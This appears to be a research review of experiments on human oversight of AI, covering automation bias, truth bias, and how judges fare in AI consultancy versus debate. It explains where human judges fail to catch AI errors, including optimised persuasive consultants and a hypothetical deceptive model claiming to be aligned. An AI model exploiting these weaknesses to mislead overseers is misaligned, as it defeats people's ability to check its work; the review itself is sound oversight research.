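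Participants caught errors they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table. But when the answer depended on understanding the rules, most accepted a wrong figure and most rejected a right one. A fixed lean toward "true" cannot produce this pattern. If the experiment had contained only mistyped numbers, the same people would have looked like careful overseers.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they said the AI was wrong. They rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, as people with a lower threshold for accepting would. The researchers describe the tendency as weak, and accuracy did not suffer (68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it). This group leaned toward accepting because it was less work, not because of trust. Accepting is also less work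 in many oversight tasks, where the judge must justify an objection but can approve an answer with one click.

Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics rejected more correct ones. The sceptics were more accurate overall, and the researchers conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably. But four out of seven suggestions were wrong, which favours a strict judge and may explain part of the sceptics' advantage. With that mix, the neutral judge from earlier would get 69 per cent right, and the equally sensitive lenient judge would get 65 per cent.

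Two other changes made no meaningful difference. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions treated later ones much like participants who began with three right ones, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. The first result counts somewhat against the idea that people adjust their trust to an AI's record, though participants could only have adjusted if they noticed the three errors. Everyone in the experiment received suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

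Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group without suggestions. They hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations. Half the quotes came from discussions in New York about vaccines and COVID-19, and half from a series in Boston about problems facing marginalised communities. For the New York quotes, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Vaccine hesitancy: Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

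Without suggestions, the annotators of the New York quotes chose 40 per cent of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen displayed the labels. They also spent longer on each quote with suggestions than without, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for that.

These figures show how readily people adopt suggestions, but not how often they accept false claims, because the labels are matters of interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that the annotators had missed. Schroeder and colleagues also draw attention to the danger of scoring an AI against labels from people who have seen its suggestions. They scored GPT-4 against the annotators' labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the right labels a model finds with how many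 of its labels are right. On the New York quotes, the same GPT-4 labels scored an average of 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. If the people who write the answer key for an oversight experiment see the AI's answers first, some of its false claims may enter the key as true, and the experiment will then mark judges correct for accepting them.

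### False news written by AI

People might also accept more false claims from AI because it writes them better. Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, tested this with 76 participants in a laboratory in Rome. In each of three phases, participants classified ten news items, of which seven were true and three were false. In the first phase, the false items were claims that had circulated publicly before fact-checkers debunked them. In the second, a model from the GPT-4 family had written the false items, but participants did not know this. In the third, the false items also came from AI, and all ten items carried an estimate from another AI system, Grok, of the probability that they were true.

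Judging by their average payment, participants got about 81 per cent of items right, compared with 70 per cent for calling every item true. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the phases, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each phase produced only 228 judgments of false items, so the false-positive rate would have had to change by roughly eight or nine percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The items also differed between phases, and everyone went through the phases in the same order.

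Manghi reports false positives as a share of all decisions, including those about true news. Three items in ten were false, so dividing these figures by 0.3 makes them comparable with the false-positive rates given here. For example, a reported 9 per cent would mean that participants believed 30 per cent of the false items.

Political views had a clearer effect than authorship. Participants tended to believe false news that suited their views and reject true news that did not, as one would expect from confirmation bias. The same person could therefore lean toward "true" on one item and "false" on the next, and averaging over all items would hide much of this pattern.

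In the third phase, participants rejected more of the true news than before. Seeing an AI's estimate seems to have made them more sceptical in general, though tiredness or harder items could also explain this. They mostly ignored Grok's weaker signals, whether or not these agreed with their own opinions.

### When an AI accuses someone of lying

Loconte and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to accept what an AI claims. Their 373 participants read people's accounts, half of them true, of events such as car accidents and operations. Participants saw an AI lie detector's verdict on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful), and gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others.

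When the AI called an account a lie, participants placed their slider an average of 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI had. When it called an account truthful, they placed it only 5.3 points further from "truthful". We can split these differences into a general tendency to be less extreme than the AI, by about 12 points in either direction, and a shift of about 7 points toward "truthful" whichever verdict the AI gave.

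People with the accurate AI pulled its verdicts about 10 points toward the middle, and people with the inaccurate AI pulled them about 15 points. Both groups also shifted verdicts 7 points toward "truthful". The AI's accuracy therefore affected how closely people followed it, but not how strongly they favoured the person telling the story.

Truth bias and automation bias conflict here, because believing the person means rejecting the AI's verdict. Loconte and colleagues suggest that truth-default theory and the social penalty for making an accusation help explain the result. Overconfidence also seems to have contributed, since participants who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its verdicts.

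Participants also departed further from the AI's score when the AI was more confident that someone was lying. The scale may exaggerate this finding, because a person who always answers halfway between the AI's score and the midpoint of the scale departs by 5 points from a score of −10 and by 20 points from a score of −40, while distrusting both scores equally. But the departures did not grow significantly with confidence when the AI judged an account truthful, so the scale may not be the whole explanation.

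Judges who received help from the accurate AI did worse than the AI alone, with an area under the curve of 0.76 compared with 0.90. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The 7-point shift cannot by itself explain the loss, because moving every rating by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The judges must have adjusted the AI's verdicts unevenly, rating some lies above true accounts that the AI had rated higher.

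People sometimes accept an AI's accusations. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people were reluctant to accuse others without support from an algorithm. Those who chose to see the algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw the predictions automatically. Perhaps people find it easier to accuse someone when they feel they share the responsibility with an AI, at least if they asked for its opinion.

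### Author, label and wording

Three things could affect whether a judge accepts "a claim made by AI": who actually wrote it, who the judge thinks wrote it, and how it is worded. The experiments combine them in different ways:

| Experiment | Who produced the claims | What judges believed |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | The researchers | An AI produced them |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4 or Llama | Some knew that they came from AI, others received no source |
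| Manghi, first two phases | People, then a GPT-4 model, for the false items | They received no source |
| Loconte and colleagues | People told the stories, and the researchers set the verdicts | An AI gave the verdicts |

Two of the four studies therefore contain no judgments by a real AI. They are useful for studying automation bias because they show how people react when they think they are dealing with an AI. But no language model wrote the claims, so these studies cannot show whether language models make false claims unusually convincing.

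Manghi's comparison of the first two phases comes closest to testing the effect of authorship. Participants saw no label, and their accuracy hardly changed when AI wrote the false items. However, the human and AI versions were different stories, so a difference in plausibility could have hidden an effect of better writing.

Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of an AI label more directly. Some annotators saw GPT-4's choices under the words "Suggested tags", while others saw the same choices under "Suggested tags from AI". The two groups did not differ notably in how helpful they found the suggestions, and both adopted them at high rates. Annotators without the label may have guessed the source anyway, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people took the suggestions simply because they came from a machine. Seeing any plausible answer on the screen may be enough to make people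 adopt it.

People probably interpret the same label differently. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the same label, but AI sceptics accepted fewer suggestions than enthusiasts. If a sample contains both groups, their reactions can cancel out, so an average effect of zero would not mean that nobody cares about the source.

The effects of wording are the least certain for AI claims. None of the four experiments compares long and short versions of the same AI claim, or fluent and clumsy ones. Loconte and colleagues varied the AI's confidence but showed it as a position on a slider, which may not affect readers the way a confident paragraph would. The evidence that length and practice make claims more believable comes from people's accounts of their own actions and opinions.

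### How large the lean is and where it reverses

Across studies of messages from people, judges rated an average of 53 to 57 per cent of messages true. The corresponding thresholds lie between about −0.2 and just below zero. This lean matters less than is often thought. For a judge with a d′ of 1, moving the threshold from zero to −0.18 raises the false-positive rate from 31 to 37 per cent.

Advice from an AI can shift people's judgments further than this. In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations lowered thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34, although the participants started out strict. The rise in Schroeder and colleagues' study, from 40 per cent to more than 80, looks far larger, but their task had no correct answers, so the rise can't be converted into a false-positive rate. We therefore have no single figure for the lean toward accepting AI claims, and we have reason not to expect one,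 because the tasks differ.

Whether people lean toward judging a claim true or false also depends on what answering "true" commits them to. People tend to believe a person's story, so they discount an AI that disputes it. They accept more suggestions when rejecting one means extra work, and they more readily believe news that fits their politics.

This matters when an AI's task is to find faults. Suppose one AI claims a colleague's program is safe and another claims it contains a deliberate flaw. Judges who give the colleague the benefit of the doubt will accept the first claim too easily and the second too reluctantly. An experimenter who records only how often judges agree with the AI could find no lean, because the two errors can cancel out, even though the judges favoured the colleague every time.

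## What happens when judges know the AI's answer before they check it?

People who use an AI usually see its answer first and then decide whether to check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments, in which judges saw the AI's answer, knew that the AI was usually right, and had to work out whether it was right this time. In both experiments, judges moved toward the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and they ended up no more accurate than the AI. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, though a sensible judge would have done some of the same things.

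### Answering what you know and trusting the AI with the rest

An earlier and more encouraging result prompted these experiments. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice exams for students and professionals. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question, too little to read the story. On both tests, people who could talk to the chatbot did better than people alone and better than the chatbot alone:

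| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

The experiment was small, with four people per test in the final results and 100 questions in each condition. Unlike real overseers, participants also learned the correct answer after every question, but their accuracy hardly improved over time.

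The judges' notes suggested that they had cross-examined the chatbot. They described resetting the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim, and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question. If these techniques produced the gain, ordinary conversation would be a promising method of oversight.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the others.

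A rough calculation shows that people who copy the chatbot whenever they don't know the answer could beat it by almost 20 percentage points without finding a flaw in any of its arguments. Suppose a person either knows the answer or guesses among four options. To score 57 per cent, they must know about 43 per cent of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If they copy the chatbot instead of guessing, and it is right 57 per cent of the time, their score rises to 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 76 per cent. Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 75 per cent.

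The calculation assumes that the chatbot does as well on questions the person doesn't know as on the others. That is probably too generous, since some questions are hard for both. The strategy could therefore explain the gain, but the calculation doesn't show that participants used it. The transcripts don't settle this either, because people talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if talking helped.

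The strategy also can't explain the result on QuALITY, where participants had no relevant prior knowledge. There the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, so here they do seem to have checked its answers.

Still, an overseer can't rely on answering the questions they know, because this helps only when they know something the AI doesn't. If a later model knew everything the participants knew and made mistakes only on the other questions, the participants would score the same as the model.

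### Questioning an AI about unfamiliar subjects

For their first experiment, which the published paper treats as preliminary, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few people know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. The AI was GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

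Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then questioned the AI, and then gave new probabilities. They could not search the web and typically spent about seven minutes on a question. They learned from the instructions that the AI was usually but not always right, and which techniques Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

Participants got 55 per cent of the questions right before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards. According to the longer preprint by Recchia and colleagues (2025), this was significantly below the AI's 75 per cent. The average probability participants gave to the AI's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent. These averages were calculated from log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50 per cent and rises as a person becomes more confident in the answer. The log-odds rose by 1.51 when the AI's answer was right and by 0.80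 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at 82 per cent after the first increase, or at 69 per cent after the second.

The preprint also allows an estimate of the false-positive rate. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, so participants failed to reject about 62 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. To reach 71 per cent accuracy overall, they must have accepted about 82 per cent of its right ones. In the bell-curve model, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.6, which indicates a clear lean toward accepting the AI's answer.

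Participants caught 72 errors, but not all of them by cross-examination. In 20 cases the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40 others participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is good at deceiving, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

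One likely reason people with access to the AI did worse than the AI is that they often overestimated what they knew. When they said at the start that they were doing more than guessing, their answers were right only 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who kept such an answer against the AI's advice would usually have done better to give it up.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, before questioning it. Their log-odds moved toward the AI's answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the other half. When the AI was wrong, they were right more often than the other half, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the two arguments and 69 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

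The participants who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). This score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other half trusted the AI more, which improved their scores because the AI was usually right. Reading both sides may therefore have helped with the questions that matter most for oversight while making people's probabilities less accurate on average.

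Offering money made no difference, but the experiment tested this only weakly. Half of the participants knew that they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of asking questions became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions. This bonus had little to do with getting their own answers right. Nobody earned it, although the closest participant's conversations raised the imitating AI's accuracy to 84.9 per cent, when 85 per cent was required.

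### Twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed judges with more time and independent sources, so they hired 106 freelancers in the UK. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. Participants stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading its answer and reasoning, and a third after about 20 minutes of web research. They could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

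Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer. In one example from the preprint, participants had to choose a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing *klaku* was that *krixa* means "scream", and its guidance suggested looking up both words.

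The guidance did not help. Participants who received it got 73 per cent of the questions right, and the others got 74 per cent. Given how little scores varied within each group, a true benefit of more than about two percentage points on these questions is unlikely. In the first of two waves, participants with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72 against 74 per cent). In the second wave the groups did about equally well, but by then the researchers had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

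Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39 per cent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The figure was 55 per cent for suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The guidance made participants move less far toward GPT-4's right answers but did not reduce how far they moved toward its wrong ones.

In the result that gave the paper its title, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after doing research that was meant to expose errors. Their confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, though it rose more for right ones. According to the preprint, this also happened in the second wave, where participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

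Participants explained their reasoning in writing, and many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", and added that the AI is right more often than not.

Increased confidence can look like improvement in such an experiment. The log-odds that participants without guidance gave to the *correct* answer rose by about 0.8 during their research, but this doesn't necessarily mean they learned anything. The AI was right on three questions in four, so anything that makes people more confident in its answers will also raise their average confidence in the correct answer. The same measure would rise if participants had spent the 20 minutes reading only pages that agreed with the AI.

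### Agreeing with the AI as a baseline

Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75 per cent in the second experiment. Participants without guidance averaged 74 per cent, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, or about two questions. We would expect scores this close together if most people agreed with the AI on most questions.

Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, and asking whether they do better than simply deferring to the AI. Deference scores as well as the AI in open consultancy but only 50 per cent in ordinary consultancy, so it is much harder to beat in open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with open consultancy by a frontier model. A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*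 (2026), also uses a consultancy baseline that doesn't force the consultant to argue for false answers.

Recchia and colleagues' result fits a wider pattern. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

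The judges in the first experiment were less accurate than someone who always agreed with the AI, but they caught some errors. Out of 100 answers, 25 of which were wrong, the judges would have caught about 9 of the wrong ones and rejected about 13 of the right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is at least one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one, they did better than always agreeing would have. An experiment that uses deference as a baseline should therefore also report how many of the AI's errors the judges caught.

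The preprint includes another comparison that the published paper leaves out. Ten people answered the 48 questions with web research but no AI, and they averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent. This comparison is too weak to show whether seeing the AI's answers held the best researchers back. The group was very small, its members were not assigned at random, and with scores this varied the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 64 to 82 per cent.

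### Is it confirmation bias?

Judges who know that an AI is usually right have good reason to move toward its answers, including some wrong ones. Whether they are biased depends on how far they move.

An undecided judge who learns that an AI with a 75 per cent record prefers answer A should give A odds of 3 to 1, which raises the log-odds by ln 3, or about 1.10. In the first experiment the average rise was 1.33, but participants had also gained evidence by questioning the AI. In the bell-curve model, a well-calibrated judge's evidence raises the log-odds of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones by the same average amount. The midpoint between the average rises for right and wrong answers therefore shows how much judges trusted the AI before weighing the evidence. Those averages were 1.51 and 0.80, so the midpoint is about 1.16, which corresponds to believing that the AI is right 76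 per cent of the time.

That is almost exactly its true record. The calculation depends on the model's assumptions, and the average may hide some people who trusted the AI far too much and others who trusted it too little. But the first experiment gives no sign that judges as a group trusted the AI too much. Measured by accuracy alone, they trusted it too little, because the threshold that gives the most correct answers at their sensitivity is about −1.8, well below their −0.6.

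The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants had already seen the AI's answer before they began their research. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. A judge who starts out 75 per cent confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should rise to 83 per cent, so it was reasonable for participants to become more confident when they found nothing. But a judge who does find a contradiction should drop to 27 per cent. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to about 60 per cent.

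The exact figures depend on the example, but research should on average lower the log-odds that judges give to wrong answers whenever the judges know how reliable their evidence is. In the second experiment, research raised those log-odds, and there are at least three possible explanations.

Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation, suggesting that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In the baby example, a page confirming that dehydration makes blood more acidic would be correct, but it wouldn't address the lost stomach acid, so it should hardly change the judge's mind.

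The evidence itself may also have been misleading. AI models learn largely from text on the web, so a misunderstanding that is common there could cause GPT-4 to give a wrong answer and also appear in the pages a judge finds when checking it. The evidence against an answer might also be harder to find than a judge could reasonably expect. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that many of the suggested research questions would have taken substantial time to pursue. In either case, an unbiased judge could become more confident in a wrong answer. This experiment had only 12 wrong answers, which is too few to show how common questions with misleading evidence are. If *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is right that training concentrates an AI's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them, these questions will become more common.

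Participants may also have been slow to trust the AI. After reading its answer, those without guidance raised the log-odds they gave the correct answer by only about 0.4 on average, when relying fully on the AI's 75 per cent record would have raised them by 0.55. Some people may have tried to find the answer themselves first and relied on the AI's record only when they failed. Their confidence would then have risen during the research, even though nothing they found had persuaded them. The participant who felt that there was "no choice" seems to have reasoned this way.

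An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to three conditions. Some would research each question without seeing the AI's answer. Others would see the answer and then do the research, as in the second experiment. The rest would see the answer and reconsider it after a pause, without doing any research. Everyone would state a probability before and after the research or pause, and the researchers would compare the changes on the questions the AI got wrong.

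If people who never saw the AI's answer also moved toward it during their research, the evidence was misleading. If only those who had seen it moved that way, knowing the answer probably affected what they searched for or how they read it. If people who only reconsidered became just as confident, the increase in confidence came from delayed trust in the AI. The comparison should use the change during the last stage, because people who have seen a reliable AI's answer have good reason to end up closer to it.

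The ten people who worked without AI were a first step toward this comparison, but their overall score of 73 per cent doesn't show whether the other participants were misled by seeing GPT-4's answers or by the evidence. If the ten scored 73 per cent both where GPT-4 was right and where it was wrong, that would suggest that seeing its answers misled the others. If they scored 90 per cent where it was right and 22 per cent where it was wrong, that would point to misleading evidence.

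### When the judge can guess what the AI would answer

Judges might be influenced by the AI's answer even if nobody shows it to them. Recchia and colleagues describe an implicit consultancy effect, in which judges who know what the AI has claimed, or think they know what it would claim, form a belief about the question before any oversight method begins. In a debate, for example, a judge may guess which side the AI would take if asked directly and favour that side from the start.

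So far this is a prediction. Judges in both experiments saw the AI's answer or could ask for it, so the results don't show whether merely guessing it has a similar effect. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods under less favourable conditions, by showing judges the AI's usual answer before applying the method. In practice, judges often have some idea of the AI's answer, so a method that works only when they have none may do worse.

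The effect would be most harmful where the AI's record is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the second experiment, judges had a good reason to trust GPT-4 because it was right on three-quarters of similar questions. An evaluator who asks a powerful model whether it is aligned has no such reason. An aligned model and one that had learned to deceive its developers would both answer yes, so the answer by itself is almost no evidence of alignment, however good the model is at law and surgery.

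## Does hearing arguments on both sides remove the lean?

In consultancy, a judge hears only one AI and can agree with it whatever it says. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer, and the judge can't agree with both. A general lean toward "true" therefore can't decide the verdict, although the judge may still favour a particular answer or speaker. In three experiments, people were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Removing the lean probably explains only a small part of that gain, but most of the fall in false positives.

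### Choosing between two claims

Suppose one AI argues that a baby's blood is too acidic and another argues that it is too alkaline. A judge with a strong truth bias may find both cases convincing, but has to choose and will pick the one that seems truer. If confident prose makes both claims seem truer by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, so the judge still picks the same one.

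In the bell-curve model, the judge now has two impressions, one for each claim. The impression of the true claim is higher by d′ on average. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the gap between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever the true claim comes out ahead, so

$$\text{accuracy in debate} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

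The criterion c does not appear in this formula. A judge with d′ = 1 is right in 76 per cent of debates, however lenient they are. In consultancy with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same judge's results depend on the threshold:

| Threshold c | False claims accepted in consultancy | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 67% | 76% |
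| −1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| −1.5 | 84% | 57% | 76% |

Even judges with no lean do seven points better in debate than in consultancy, because they hear two cases instead of one. The gap is wider for more lenient judges, but only because they do worse in consultancy. An experiment comparing the two protocols may therefore make debate look better than it is.

Akbir Khan, first author on the 2024 debate experiments, made the forced-choice argument in an online discussion. He said he could write plausible arguments for and against the claim that √3 is a rational number. A non-expert might accept either argument on its own but would have to choose between them in a debate.

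This protection depends on how the experimenter words the two answers. "Too acidic" and "too alkaline" are both ordinary statements, so truth bias helps them equally. If the debaters instead argue over whether a single claim is true, a judge who tends to believe the claim as written will favour the debater who defends it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used debates of this kind about COVID-19, so truth bias could have had some influence on its judges.

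### Ten percentage points

Michael and colleagues mostly used human experts, many from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began, when some of the participants had changed.

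In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with AI debaters and 78 per cent with AI consultants. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, for 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Judges reached the correct answer in 70 per cent of debates and 60 per cent of consultancies.

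Two of these papers give enough detail to estimate how much the lean contributed. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. If half of the consultants defended wrong answers, judges must have accepted about 88 per cent of the right ones. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended on the consultant's side in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. The consultant sometimes argued that a claim about COVID-19 was false, so this is a lean toward the consultant more than toward "true". The thresholds in the two experiments are about −0.5 and −0.7 respectively, both clearly lenient.

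The next table shows what the bell-curve model predicts if we keep the judges' sensitivity, remove the lean, and then add a second, independent case:

| | Michael and colleagues, human experts | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, measured | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| Consultancy without a lean, predicted | 76% | 81% | 63% |
| Debate, predicted | 84% | 89% | 68% |
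| Debate, measured | 84% | 78% | 70% |

With human experts and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, removing the lean adds only two or three points of accuracy. Most of the remaining gain comes from hearing the second side's case. We would expect removing the lean to add little, because a moderate lean hardly affects accuracy on an evenly split set.

For false positives, the proportions are reversed. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment accepted 40 per cent of the human consultants' wrong answers. They would have accepted about 24 per cent without the lean, and they chose the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time in debate. The corresponding figures in Rahman and colleagues' experiment are 63, 37 and 30 per cent. Removing the lean therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the fall in false positives in both experiments. Judges in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment who read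 a case for each answer also did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

These estimates are rough. Michael and colleagues had only 96 human consultancies, so the 74 per cent figure could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The close match between predicted and measured debate accuracy is partly luck.

The GPT-4 results also show that the prediction can fail. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended a right one, so they leaned against the consultant. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and that judges who caught it in a lie could conclude its answer was wrong, whereas when it was honest they could never be sure it wasn't lying. GPT-4 also debated poorly. It repeated its quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments, which may explain why adding a second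 GPT-4 did not help.

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both examined the judges' mistakes. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they never got the decisive passage out of a consultant who was hiding it. A debater who knows the story can quote that passage. In debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence in 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes, and the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply, in 25 per cent.

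### More persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as the AI gets better at persuading. They had one model write several versions of each argument and a second model pick the most convincing one. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge agreed with them more often and its accuracy fell. The judge's accuracy rose when debaters became more persuasive.

The judge in these tests was GPT-4-Turbo, so the results may not hold for people. Evidence from human judges is limited. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 80 per cent of the time with GPT-4 as consultant and 74 per cent with skilled human consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

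Khan and colleagues suspect that their models already argued well for right answers, because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and that selecting the most persuasive arguments mainly improved the case for wrong answers. But some of the decline in accuracy follows from the experiment's design. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50 per cent. If the consultant had been right nine times in ten, a judge who agreed with it more often might well have become more accurate.

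### Is a half-wrong consultant a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks with AI judges, but they warned that consultancy was probably "a weak baseline to beat" because the consultant was wrong half of the time. People rarely rely on an AI that is wrong so often. If the realistic alternative to debate is a mostly reliable AI that chooses its own answer, these experiments used the wrong baseline.

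Michael and colleagues gave two reasons for assigning the answer at random. Random assignment gives the judge the same starting odds in both protocols, so knowledge of the AI's record can't favour either one. It also guarantees the deliberate deception that their worst-case version of RLHF requires.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people who oversee a deployed AI often review a single model's answer, so the arrangement is less artificial than the share of wrong answers.

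Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that developers can let a possibly deceptive AI choose its answer if they train it to be as convincing as possible. Khan doubted this would be as safe, since a non-expert who hears only one side has so much trouble telling truth from lies. No experiment described here settles their disagreement, because none trained the AI on the judges' verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues compared the untrained versions, using AI judges. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other opposed it. Judges agreed with the AI's preferred answer less often than in open consultancy, which made them slightly less accurate when that answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

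Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each kind of error is. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, a judge who always agrees with it gets 90 right and catches none of its errors. A debate judge who is right 84 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is right, gets 84 right, catching about 8 of the 10 errors but rejecting about 14 correct answers. Debate is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

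Reweighting the error rates from a half-wrong consultancy to represent a more reliable AI would probably underestimate false positives, because judges who know that the AI is usually right have good reason to lower their thresholds for accepting its claims. The half-wrong version is useful for studying how judges cope with deception, and open consultancy is useful for estimating how they would do with an AI they have reason to trust. Recchia and colleagues also describe a 2025 critique that proposed measuring how strongly a protocol rewards telling the truth over deceiving.

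Another way to avoid the dispute is to compare debate with no help. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 63 per cent of the time before debate and 70 per cent afterwards. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61 per cent before and 60 per cent after. Debate's advantage is therefore seven points when compared with no help, and ten when compared with consultancy. For Kenton and colleagues' AI judges, debate clearly beat answering alone when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, but the advantage was small or absent on most other tasks.

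### Judges who already hold a view

A debate judge can't favour both claims, but can easily favour the one they already believed. In the bell-curve model, suppose a prior belief makes the false claim seem one unit truer. For a judge with d′ = 1, this cancels the true claim's advantage and lowers accuracy from 76 to 50 per cent. If the belief favours the true claim instead, accuracy rises to 92 per cent.

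Michael and colleagues could not study whether debate removes a lean, because their judges knew nothing about the stories and began close to 50 per cent confidence. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people have strong opinions about it. Judges who began at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one in only a third of debates. Among those who began less than 40 per cent confident in a wrong answer, about three-fifths switched.

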